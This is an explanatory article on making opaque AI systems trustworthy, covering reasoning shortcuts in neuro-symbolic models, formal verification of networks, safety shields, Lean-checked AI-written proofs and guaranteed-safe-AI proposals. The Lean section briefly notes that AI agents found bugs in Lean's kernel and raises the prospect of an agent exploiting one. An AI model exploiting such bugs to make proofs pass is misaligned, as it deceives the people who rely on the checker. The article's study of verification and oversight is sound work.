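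These comparisons all use weather from within a few years of the training data, so none tests a substantially different climate. Engelke told Tandon that hybrid models could offer the "best of both worlds", and the preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives the example of NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024. At each time step, a numerical core solves the equations for the large-scale movement of air, heat and moisture, and a neural network estimates the effect of smaller processes, such as clouds, in each column of air. The program then adds the two changes together. Because it can calculate through the numerical core how small changes to the network would affect a forecast, developers can train the network on the accuracy of forecasts several days ahead.

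NeuralGCM's forecasts are about as good as those of ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main test of record heat because its archived forecasts contain no temperatures near the ground. Kochkov and colleagues report that NeuralGCM does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. A physical core therefore does not guarantee good forecasts in a much warmer world. The equations for the movement of air still hold, but a network that estimates the effects of clouds can fail, as Beucler and colleagues found with networks whose inputs they had not rescaled.

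## Combining neural networks with logical rules

NeuralGCM combines a neural network with the equations for moving air. A neuro-symbolic model instead combines one with a program of rules about explicit symbols, such as "pedestrian" or "7". The network turns an image into symbols, and the program works out the answer from them. People can read and change the rules and see which symbols led to an answer, so this design comes close to what critics of black boxes ask for. In the models described here, the rules stay fixed and training changes only the network, whereas KBANN translated its rules into weights that training could alter.

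### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example is adding handwritten digits. Robin Manhaeve and colleagues used it in 2018 to introduce DeepProbLog, a programming language for neuro-symbolic models. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of the two digits, with no labels for the individual digits.

Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2, and a training example shows a 1 and a 2 with the total 3. One training step goes like this:

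1. The network reads each image separately and gives every digit a probability. For the first image it gives 0.1 to "0", 0.7 to "1" and 0.2 to "2". For the second it gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.
2. The program finds the pairs that add up to 3, which are 1 + 2 and 2 + 1.
3. It multiplies the probabilities within each pair and adds the results: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46. This is the model's probability for the right total.
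4. The loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. It would be zero if the model were certain of the right total.
5. The error flows back through the program to the network. The pair 1 + 2 supplies 0.42 of the 0.46, or 91%, so training pushes the first image's probability for "1" up from 0.70 towards 0.91. It pushes "2" down from 0.20 towards 0.09, and "0" down from 0.10 towards zero, because no available digit makes 3 when added to 0.

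In general, if c stands for a combination of symbols and x for the input, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c that gives y under the rules.

An answer that contradicts the rules has a probability of exactly zero. Semantic loss uses the same sum, but only as a penalty during training.

The sum can become very long. Two images of digits from 0 to 9 have 100 possible combinations, and five images have 100,000. Some systems rearrange the calculation to avoid repeating steps, and others keep only the most probable combinations. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) name the amount of computation required as one of the field's two main problems. They reject the common view that these methods cannot scale, and cite a protein-design system that uses approximations to handle thousands of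 interacting amino acids. The other main problem they name is making sure that the network and the rules give the symbols the same meaning.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a car follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go", and its training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can learn to report every pedestrian as a red light without ever making the car do the wrong thing.

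| In the image | Symbols the network reports | Car's action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop |

Suppose engineers put this network into an ambulance and add a rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Someone steps into the road, and the network detects the red light but not the pedestrian. The program then applies its rule correctly to false information, and the ambulance drives on.

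Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, where a model gives accurate answers that obey the rules by attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols. The ink marks around skin lesions misled a network because of a quirk in the data, but a reasoning shortcut doesn't need one. The wrong reading can fit all of the car's training images even if they contain no errors and cover every combination of pedestrians and lights.

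A reasoning shortcut does no harm to the car's driving unless engineers reuse the symbols under a rule other than the original. But it also makes the model's explanations false. For example, the car would report that it stopped for a red light on a street with no traffic lights.

Some shortcuts are even simpler. Marra and colleagues describe a network that must read three images so that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by calling every image a 0. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) use the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". A network can obey this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never calling an upside-down image a 9. Takemura and Inoue report that tying each network output to a single logical symbol reduces such failures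 on digit tasks.

### Four causes and an impossibility result

Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four features of the training.

The first is the rule itself. Three situations lead to "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. A flexible network can report each situation as any of the three, so there are 3³ = 27 ways of reading the street that give the right action for every image. Only one of them is correct. If each situation led to a different action, only the correct reading would fit.

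The second is the choice of training examples. Suppose a network that reads digits one at a time is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both totals right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading, because the first new sum fixes the value of 5 and the other values then follow.

The third is the training objective, which usually scores only the final answer. If the network also had to redraw each image from its symbols, it could not use one symbol for both 2 and 5. The fourth is how much the network's design restricts what it can learn. A network that looks at both digits together can swap them without changing the total, but one that reads each image separately cannot.

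Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that correct answers alone cannot rule out shortcuts, in which a network gets the answers right but the symbols wrong. If at least one answer in the data fits more than one combination of symbols, and the network is flexible enough, some version of the network makes no errors in its answers while its error on the symbols is unlimited. The error on the symbols is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct symbols, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. More data does not help. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network, but Marconato and colleagues list many experiments in which training did find shortcuts.

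A more encouraging theorem, by Kaifu Wang and colleagues (2023), applies when the same network reads each image separately and the rule gives a different answer for each set of identical digits. Addition meets this second condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different totals. Reducing the error in the totals then also reduces the error in the digits, provided the training examples include pairs of identical digits. However, the number of examples the theorem requires grows at least in proportion to 1/εᵏ, where ε is the permitted error in the digits and k is the number of images. Halving that error takes at least four times as many examples with two images and at least 32 times as many with five.

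Engineers can sometimes check before training whether their rules allow shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give an example with the digits 0 to 3 in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. If the network learns only that 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight ways of matching the four digits to four symbols are consistent with those sums. Fixing the meaning of "1" leaves two. The paper says four, which is correct only if two digits may share a symbol. Their program finds the alternatives and adds constraints until only the intended meaning remains. They also prove that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules.

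### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy acts on one of the four causes. The table summarises the main ones that Marconato and colleagues review.

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | People mark pedestrians and red lights in the training images | Expensive, and in the worst case every combination needs labels |
| Add rules | If a light cannot be red and green at once, the network cannot report a pedestrian at a green light as a red light | Takes expertise, and some rules, such as addition, leave nothing to add |
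| Train on several tasks | The same symbols have to work under several rules | Every task needs its own labels |
| Use prototypes | The network compares each image with a few labelled examples | Needs few labels, but examples of a concept must resemble each other |
| Redraw the input | The network cannot merge symbols that look different | Needs another network, and is impractical for street scenes |
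| Read objects separately | The network cannot confuse one object's properties with another's | Another program must first find the objects |
| Encourage varied symbols | Training penalises using only a few symbols | Cheap, but nothing guarantees the right meanings |

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, and concept bottleneck models usually rely on it. But it gives up one of the main attractions of neuro-symbolic training, which is learning symbols from answers alone. A driving model with 21 yes/no symbols has about 2.1 million possible combinations, far too many to label. A model trained on images and text could supply labels more cheaply, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

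It is also easy to misjudge whether a remedy has worked. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on products as well as sums. In their example, the network sees 4 and 5 (sum 9, product 20) and 3 and 2 (sum 5, product 6). It can still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because order affects neither sums nor products, although they say that only the correct reading fits. Asking the network which digit is larger would rule out this swap, but combining that question with sums alone would leave a different shortcut.

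Another approach is to leave the shortcuts in place and try to reveal them. In 2024 Marconato and several of the same researchers trained groups of networks to give the right answers while differing as much as possible in the symbols they assign. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights, while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both symbols but high confidence for green lights, which every network has to recognise. Engineers can then focus their labelling on the uncertain symbols. The method requires training five to ten networks instead of one.

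### Concept scores on real streets

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) measured whether DeepProbLog's symbols were correct using BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with the correct driving actions and 21 possible reasons for them, such as a pedestrian or a red light. It also used a digit-addition task with a limited set of pairs, which makes shortcuts possible.

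For the streets, they used the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every instance of a concept without false alarms, and 0 if it finds none. They also measured collapse, the share of concept combinations that a model should tell apart but never uses. The second row of the table shows a model that first trained on a few labelled images, and the third shows one that compares images with labelled prototypes.

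| DeepProbLog model | Digits read correctly | Street concepts (F1) | Street concepts (collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 8% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Trained on a few labels first | 64% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Prototypes | 97% | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Without labels, the model read digits no better than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. With one labelled image of each digit, the prototypes almost solved the problem. On the street images, with 126 of them labelled, the prototypes doubled the score, but it remained very low. The improvement is also smaller than the spread reported with each score, which is 0.13 to 0.15. The fall in collapse is clearer, but a model that uses more of its symbols can still use them wrongly.

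Marconato and colleagues list four other remedies, including labelling the concepts, that researchers have tested on the street scenes in BDD-OIA. None prevented every shortcut, so a remedy's success on digits is weak evidence that it will work for driving.

### Rules against plain networks

Low concept scores do not show whether a model with rules is better or worse than a plain network. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They trained pairs of models that processed the input with the same kind of network. One model in each pair then used further network layers to produce the answer, while the other used a program written in Scallop, a neuro-symbolic language that keeps only the most probable combinations of symbols.

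They also attacked the models with small changes to the inputs, chosen with full knowledge of the network and the rules. The table shows the share of its accuracy that each model lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% loss. The ranges cover versions that keep different numbers of combinations.

| Task | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, with rules | Lost to attack, plain network | Lost to attack, with rules |
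|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 98% | 99% | 8% | 5% |
| Add three digits | 98% | 98% | 18% | 7% |
| Add five digits | 28% | 96–97% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% | 98–99% | 31% | 7–9% |
| Recognise objects (CIFAR-10) | 77% | 71–72% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identify leaves | 86% | 81–85% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Trace a path | 73% | 73% | 71% | 97–99% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86% | 85–88% | 66% | 81–87% |

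The largest difference between the two models is in adding five digits. There are 46 possible totals, and some are very rare. For example, a total of 0 requires five zeros, which happens once in 100,000 random draws. The plain network has to learn from examples how to turn five images into each total, while the model with rules has addition built in and can learn to recognise individual digits from any total. This shows that rules help a network learn from indirect labels. It is weaker evidence that rules help when the digits themselves are labelled, because an engineer could then train an ordinary digit reader and add up its outputs.

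Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test of robustness, because both models were almost equally accurate on ordinary images. The model with rules lost much less accuracy to attacks. Fog, blur and other damage to the images reduced its accuracy by only 13–15%, compared with 28% for the plain network. A network that has to learn how to count can pick up misleading patterns from the training images, which a program that counts exactly avoids.

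The benefit of adding rules when data were scarce also depended on the task. With 5% of the training data, the model with rules added three digits correctly 92% of the time, against 18% for the plain network. On CIFAR-10, with the same share of the data, the model with rules was 30% accurate, against 41% for the plain network.

The CIFAR-10 rules described each class by concepts such as "has wings" or "has hooves". A cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, which a small photograph rarely shows. Planes have wheels, but these are usually not visible in flight. The rules are true, but they require the network to report things that are not in the picture. The network can get the answer right by recognising a cat in the ordinary way and then reporting claws that are not visible, in which case the concept adds nothing to the classification.

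The concepts were visible features such as shape and texture for leaves, and the sounds that make up words for speech. The best versions of the models with rules were about as accurate as the plain network, but the models with rules were easier to attack. For speech, the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers was 6.5 percentage points for the plain network and ranged from 2.6 to 11.2 for the models with rules, depending on the version. The models with rules also tended to have larger worst-case errors in their confidence estimates, even on tasks where they were more accurate.

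### The path that nobody traced

In the path-tracing task, a model must determine whether a line connects two dots in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The rule-based model's network predicted which pixels contained a dot and which neighbouring pixels were connected. The program then checked whether these connections joined the dots.

Both models were right about 73% of the time, so the test scores gave no reason to prefer either. Richards and colleagues then plotted the reported dots and connections on top of the images and found that they did not match the real ones. The network had reported nearly the same small circuit for every image, switching a single dot on or off to make the program answer yes or no.

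The inspection showed that the program was not tracing the path. The model told connected dots from unconnected ones better than chance, but it did so inside the network, where nobody could follow the process, and the rules only passed on the result. An engineer who had read the program without looking at the symbols would have believed that the model traced paths.

The researchers could compare the model's symbols with the image. The plain network lacks this advantage because its internal numbers have no intended meaning to compare. The researchers needed no special tool and did not have to guess the shortcut in advance. But the inspection did not repair the model, and it was easy because the symbols had positions that the researchers could draw on a picture. It also doesn't show that the plain network was free of shortcuts, since there was no similar plot to check.

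Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to the model's weakness under attack, when it gave the right answer for only 1–2% of images, compared with about 21% for the plain network. A circuit that depends on one dot is a plausible target. However, the models for leaves and speech were also easier to attack than plain networks, with no such shortcut reported, so this one example can't establish the cause of the weakness.

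### How often researchers measure trustworthiness

Few comparisons are this broad. Richards and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review by Cyprien Michel-Delétie and Md Kamruzzaman Sarker, which found little work on aspects of trustworthiness other than interpretability. Brandon Colelough and William Regli reviewed 167 neuro-symbolic papers from 2020 to 2024 with published code and found that 28% dealt with explainability or trustworthiness. If some of those papers only discussed these qualities, the share that measured them must be smaller.

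Even interpretability is less common than the name "neuro-symbolic" suggests. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies by whether a person could read the information passing between the network and the rules, and whether a person could follow the decision. They placed 74 in the lowest group and 110 in the next, where a person could do both only in part, and rated the remaining seven higher.

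Their strict standard puts a method by Marconato and colleagues in the lowest group, even though its rules are written out as formulas, because the network that supplies the concepts is still opaque. The pedestrian example supports this strictness, since the rule there is readable and the explanation is still false. Another reviewer might rate the method higher for its readable rules.

Marra and colleagues express similar reservations about their own field in an assessment written after a workshop in October 2026. They regard neuro-symbolic models as interpretable by design only if the reasoning is simple enough and the symbols have the intended meanings. Even then, the explanation covers the program's steps but not how the network produced the symbols. They add that a guarantee about the rules protects users only if the rules match what the users meant.

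They describe generalisation to unfamiliar cases as a direction for research, with encouraging results in structured settings. Models that learned to add short numbers have also added longer ones, and models trained on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks have handled more. The rules of these tasks don't change as the problem grows. The rule to stop for pedestrians doesn't change in a snowstorm either, but pedestrians look different, and the network still has to recognise them.

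The difficulty is smaller when the input already consists of symbols. Marra and colleagues point to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, and to language models that work with the proof checker Lean. A network proposes a proof and a program checks every step. The formal language defines each symbol, so the checker doesn't need a network to interpret it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they intended.

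## What can be proved or checked about a model

Engineers can trust a mathematical proof that passes a proof checker, whatever produced it. They would like similar certainty about a network that decides when a car brakes. To get it, they first need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification then proves mathematically that the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, which rules out even rare failures within that set. A test on 18,400 images measures only average performance, so a network that does well on it may still fail on one image in 10,000.

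Engineers can seek such certainty about the network itself, the actions a car or robot takes, or a single output. For actions, they use a shield, a rule-based layer that blocks forbidden ones.

| What is checked | What becomes certain | What people still assume | What people must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained network | Its outputs stay within limits for a whole set of inputs | The set and the limits cover what matters | The specification |
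| Every action, by a shield | The system never takes a forbidden action | The sensors report the situation correctly | The rules and the physics behind them |
| One output | That output is correct | The formal statement says what people meant | The statement |

None of these requires anyone to follow how the network reaches its outputs.

### Proofs about a trained network

Suppose one unit of a network calculates ReLU(2a − b). ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and b from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest value of 2a − b is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If the car stops whenever this output exceeds 0.4, this calculation proves that it stops for all the infinitely many combinations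 of a and b in these ranges.

A program can repeat the calculation layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer as the inputs to the next. The program needs the weights, so an outsider who can only submit images can't run it. Nobody has to know what a and b stand for, or why training produced the weights 2 and −1. A computer can therefore sometimes verify a black box, although Wörmann and colleagues are right that people cannot easily do so.

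This method's weakness is that it doesn't track how quantities are related. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and a network subtracts one unit that outputs x from another that also outputs x, the result is x − x, which is always 0. But the method uses only each unit's range, [0, 1], so it pairs the smallest value of one with the largest of the other and gets [−1, 1]. Over many layers, such errors can make the range too wide to prove anything.

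One remedy is to split the inputs. With x in [0, 0.5] or in [0.5, 1], the range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] in each half, and further splits shrink it further. Another is to track formulas in x instead of only ranges. For example, when x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never more than 1, but ranges alone give a limit of 2. On that interval, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds the line (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which is the right limit.

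Using a range that is too wide is safe, because if the wide range is acceptable, so is the true one inside it. If the wide range is not acceptable, the program has to split again, and the number of splits can grow exponentially. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of these states. The best programs settle most of them without examining each one.

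### The aircraft networks and the competition

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, and researchers tried replacing an early version of the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, which are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn.

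In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of such networks. They used it to prove that dozens of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program also found an input that violated a different property.

Some of the original proofs took days, and other attempts never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs now answer all 186 standard questions about these networks within 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

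The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, while modern language models can have hundreds of billions. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part. The harder questions were about image networks. For two of these, with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, it settled 160 of 200 questions. The α,β-CROWN team had set these 200 questions itself and left out any that a simple method could answer.

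Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on the CIFAR-10 images. In their figures, "proved" means that the network classifies the image correctly and that no permitted change to its pixels can alter the answer.

| Network | Permitted change to each pixel (of 255 levels) | Correct | Correct and proved | Ran out of time |
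|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks can exceed 95% accuracy on these pictures. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the program could prove less about it, partly because more proof attempts ran out of time.

The verifying programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even the winner did so once. The mathematics behind the programs usually assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm. This would be especially useful for entrants like Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

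A correct proof about a network can still leave out the property people care about. The earlier proofs of the ACAS Xu properties were sound, but those properties describe single pieces of advice, and a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft move in between. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed complete encounters under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They still found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

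### Shields that block forbidden actions

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed in 2018 how to put a shield around an agent that learns by trial and error. A shield resembles the layers that correct a network's output, but it can also take an action's consequences into account.

Suppose a car's network chooses an action every half second, and the shield has to prevent it from hitting a stationary obstacle. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and the network wants to accelerate at 3 metres per second every second. The shield calculates:

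1. In half a second the car would cover 7.3 metres and reach 55 km/h.
2. From that speed, braking on a dry road would take another 17.2 metres.
3. So accelerating is allowed only if the obstacle is at least 24.6 metres away. Otherwise the shield tests a gentler action, and if none passes, it brakes.

A short proof shows that the shield keeps the car from ever hitting the obstacle. The car starts in a state from which it can stop in time. Every action the shield allows leads to another such state, and if it allows none, the car can still brake in time. The same argument applies to each half second that follows. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would hold for one with random weights, and engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

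The proof does include the grip of the road and the distance to the obstacle. If the shield assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car needs 30.2 metres to brake but has only 17.2, so it hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h. If the camera doesn't report the obstacle at all, the shield approves every action. Marra and colleagues note that the guarantees of shields in general depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. A shield that allows for uncertain perception may offer only a probabilistic guarantee, and looking further ahead can take much more computation.

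A shield therefore removes the need to test the planning network for this hazard, but engineers still need tests to find out how often the camera misses something. They can set the shield to react to doubtful detections too, but the car will then brake for shadows more often. Uber delayed emergency responses by one second to avoid that kind of false alarm.

Moving obstacles require further assumptions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, assumes limits on how hard other drivers brake and accelerate. It guarantees only that a car following the rules will not cause a crash, because no rule can stop another driver from hitting it.

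Shields work best when a simple sensor can measure what the rule refers to. In many factories, a laser scanner stops a robot arm when anything comes too close. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the protected zone must extend at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's stopping distance. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, because it stops the arm for any nearby object, such as a trolley. A factory can tolerate the unnecessary stops, but a car that braked for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it.

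Shields can also act during training, keeping an agent from trying dangerous actions on real equipment. This matters for robots that learn by trial and error, because an ordinary penalty comes only after the damage is done.

### Checking one output at a time

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a model factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the model works or how accurate it has been in the past.

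The proof checker Lean does the same for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof written in Lean's formal language, even if the proof runs to millions of lines that nobody has read. Users don't have to trust the opaque model that wrote the proof, which makes this the clearest exception to the claim that black boxes are unfit for work where errors matter.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. The release covers 372 problems, of which OpenAI says 63% are fully solved, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. OpenAI says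 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

Lean guarantees that a formal statement has been proved, but people still have to check that it is the intended theorem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The formal version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

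People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement accidentally made too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody typed that n must be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a trivial proof.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) where the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, by Xena's account, nobody had checked this systematically.

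How much people have to read depends on the theorem. Lean's standard library already contains a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, built from definitions that experts have checked. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean in October 2026, is much harder to state. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. Reading those 5,600 lines is a serious job, but much less work than reading the proof.

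People also have to trust the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents proved very good at finding bugs in it. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under close human supervision. Another, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, which guards against faults in the software that runs con-leche.

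*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Mathematicians must still trust the official kernel, which checked con-leche's own proof, and that proof's assumption that standard set theory is free of contradictions. But these assumptions are the same for every theorem, so experts can examine them once rather than examine each new model.

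### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Eamon Duede explains why opacity does so little harm here using a distinction Hans Reichenbach drew in the 1930s between the context of discovery, or how somebody arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, or the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may think of a structure in a dream, but other chemists will judge it by experiments. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede argues that a network's opacity matters when scientists offer its output as a reason for believing something, but not when the output only suggests where to look.

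One of his examples comes from the study of knots. In 2021 mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, then used an attribution method to see which ones the network relied on. This led them to a conjecture. Their first version was false, but they found a corrected version and proved it in the ordinary way, without using the network.

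Duede's distinction also applies to OpenAI's manuscripts, except that a model wrote the justification too. This is acceptable for a formal proof because the proof checker verifies it independently of the model. Human readers have to check the manuscripts without Lean code, and with hundreds of papers arriving in one day, there may be too few readers.

The distinction is less helpful for a car, which acts on the output "drive on" immediately, so that discovery and justification happen at once.

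### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The most useful specification for the car would be "if the image shows a pedestrian in the road, the output is 'stop'". The output condition is easy to formalise, but the image condition needs a formula over all the pixel values that is true exactly when they show a pedestrian in the road. Nobody can write such a formula, and if someone could, it would detect pedestrians without a network.

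ACAS Xu was a convenient example because it avoids this specification gap. Other equipment has already detected the aircraft, so ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of these numbers, which isn't possible for "a child between two parked cars".

Researchers have found partial substitutes. The most common is to take an image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. The label removes the need to define a pedestrian, but the proof covers only near-copies of that image. A change of two brightness levels is barely visible, while a snowflake in front of a dark coat can change a pixel by 200 levels. One set of questions in the 2026 competition covers camera movements, some of only a hundredth of a millimetre.

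Another substitute is to let a second network define the images. In one competition task, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four more numbers vary the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the chosen distance. A proof can then cover every image the generator draws for a range of distances and surroundings. The two best programs settled 20 of the 21 questions and found violations in 12.

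A violation does not show which network is at fault. The estimator may have misjudged a good image, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. A successful proof is also limited, because it covers only images that the generator can draw. If the generator's training images contained no snow, the proof is unlikely to cover snow, and the problem of distribution shift has moved from the estimator to the generator.

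Engineers can also rewrite the requirement in terms of something measurable, as they do for the factory scanner with "anything within range". Or they can write rules about symbols such as "pedestrian" and have a network supply the symbols, but then a reasoning shortcut can satisfy every rule while giving the symbols the wrong meanings. No proof about the network can show that the rules and symbols mean what people intended, because that is a claim about the world, so the argument for it belongs in an assurance case.

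### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from small components to powerful AI systems in general. In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
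- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may be about probabilities. For a delivery robot, the world model might assume that people move at no more than 3 metres per second and that the scanner detects 99.99% of them. The specification might allow at most one collision in a hundred million hours, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot's controller, which could be a black box, keeps the collision rate within that limit.

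Britain's public Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme on this approach in 2024, called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director.

The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. The philosopher James Fetzer raised an early version in 1988, arguing that a proof can cover a program as a mathematical object but not the physical machine that runs it. Andrew Dickson applied the objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that researchers lack the rules and measurements to model things like human biology well enough for strong proofs, and should not expect AI to remove this obstacle soon.

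Simple arithmetic shows how much the objection matters. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If the proof gives an ε of one in a billion but there is a 1% chance (δ) that the model leaves out something important, the engineers cannot promise a risk of failure below about 1%. Improving the proof would not help. They can reduce δ only with evidence about the world, such as tests, experience and independent review.

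Experience with verified software suggests that δ deserves the attention. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run on several computers at once, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, mistakes in the specifications and faults in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had verified, so the proofs had worked where they applied.

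Supporters of the proposal answer that a world model need not be complete, because it can allow for a wide range of possibilities and the system can switch to a simple backup when observations contradict the model. This is a good answer for a warehouse robot or a power grid, where engineers know most of what can happen. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that writes software and advises millions of people, because nobody has a usable model of everything its words might cause.

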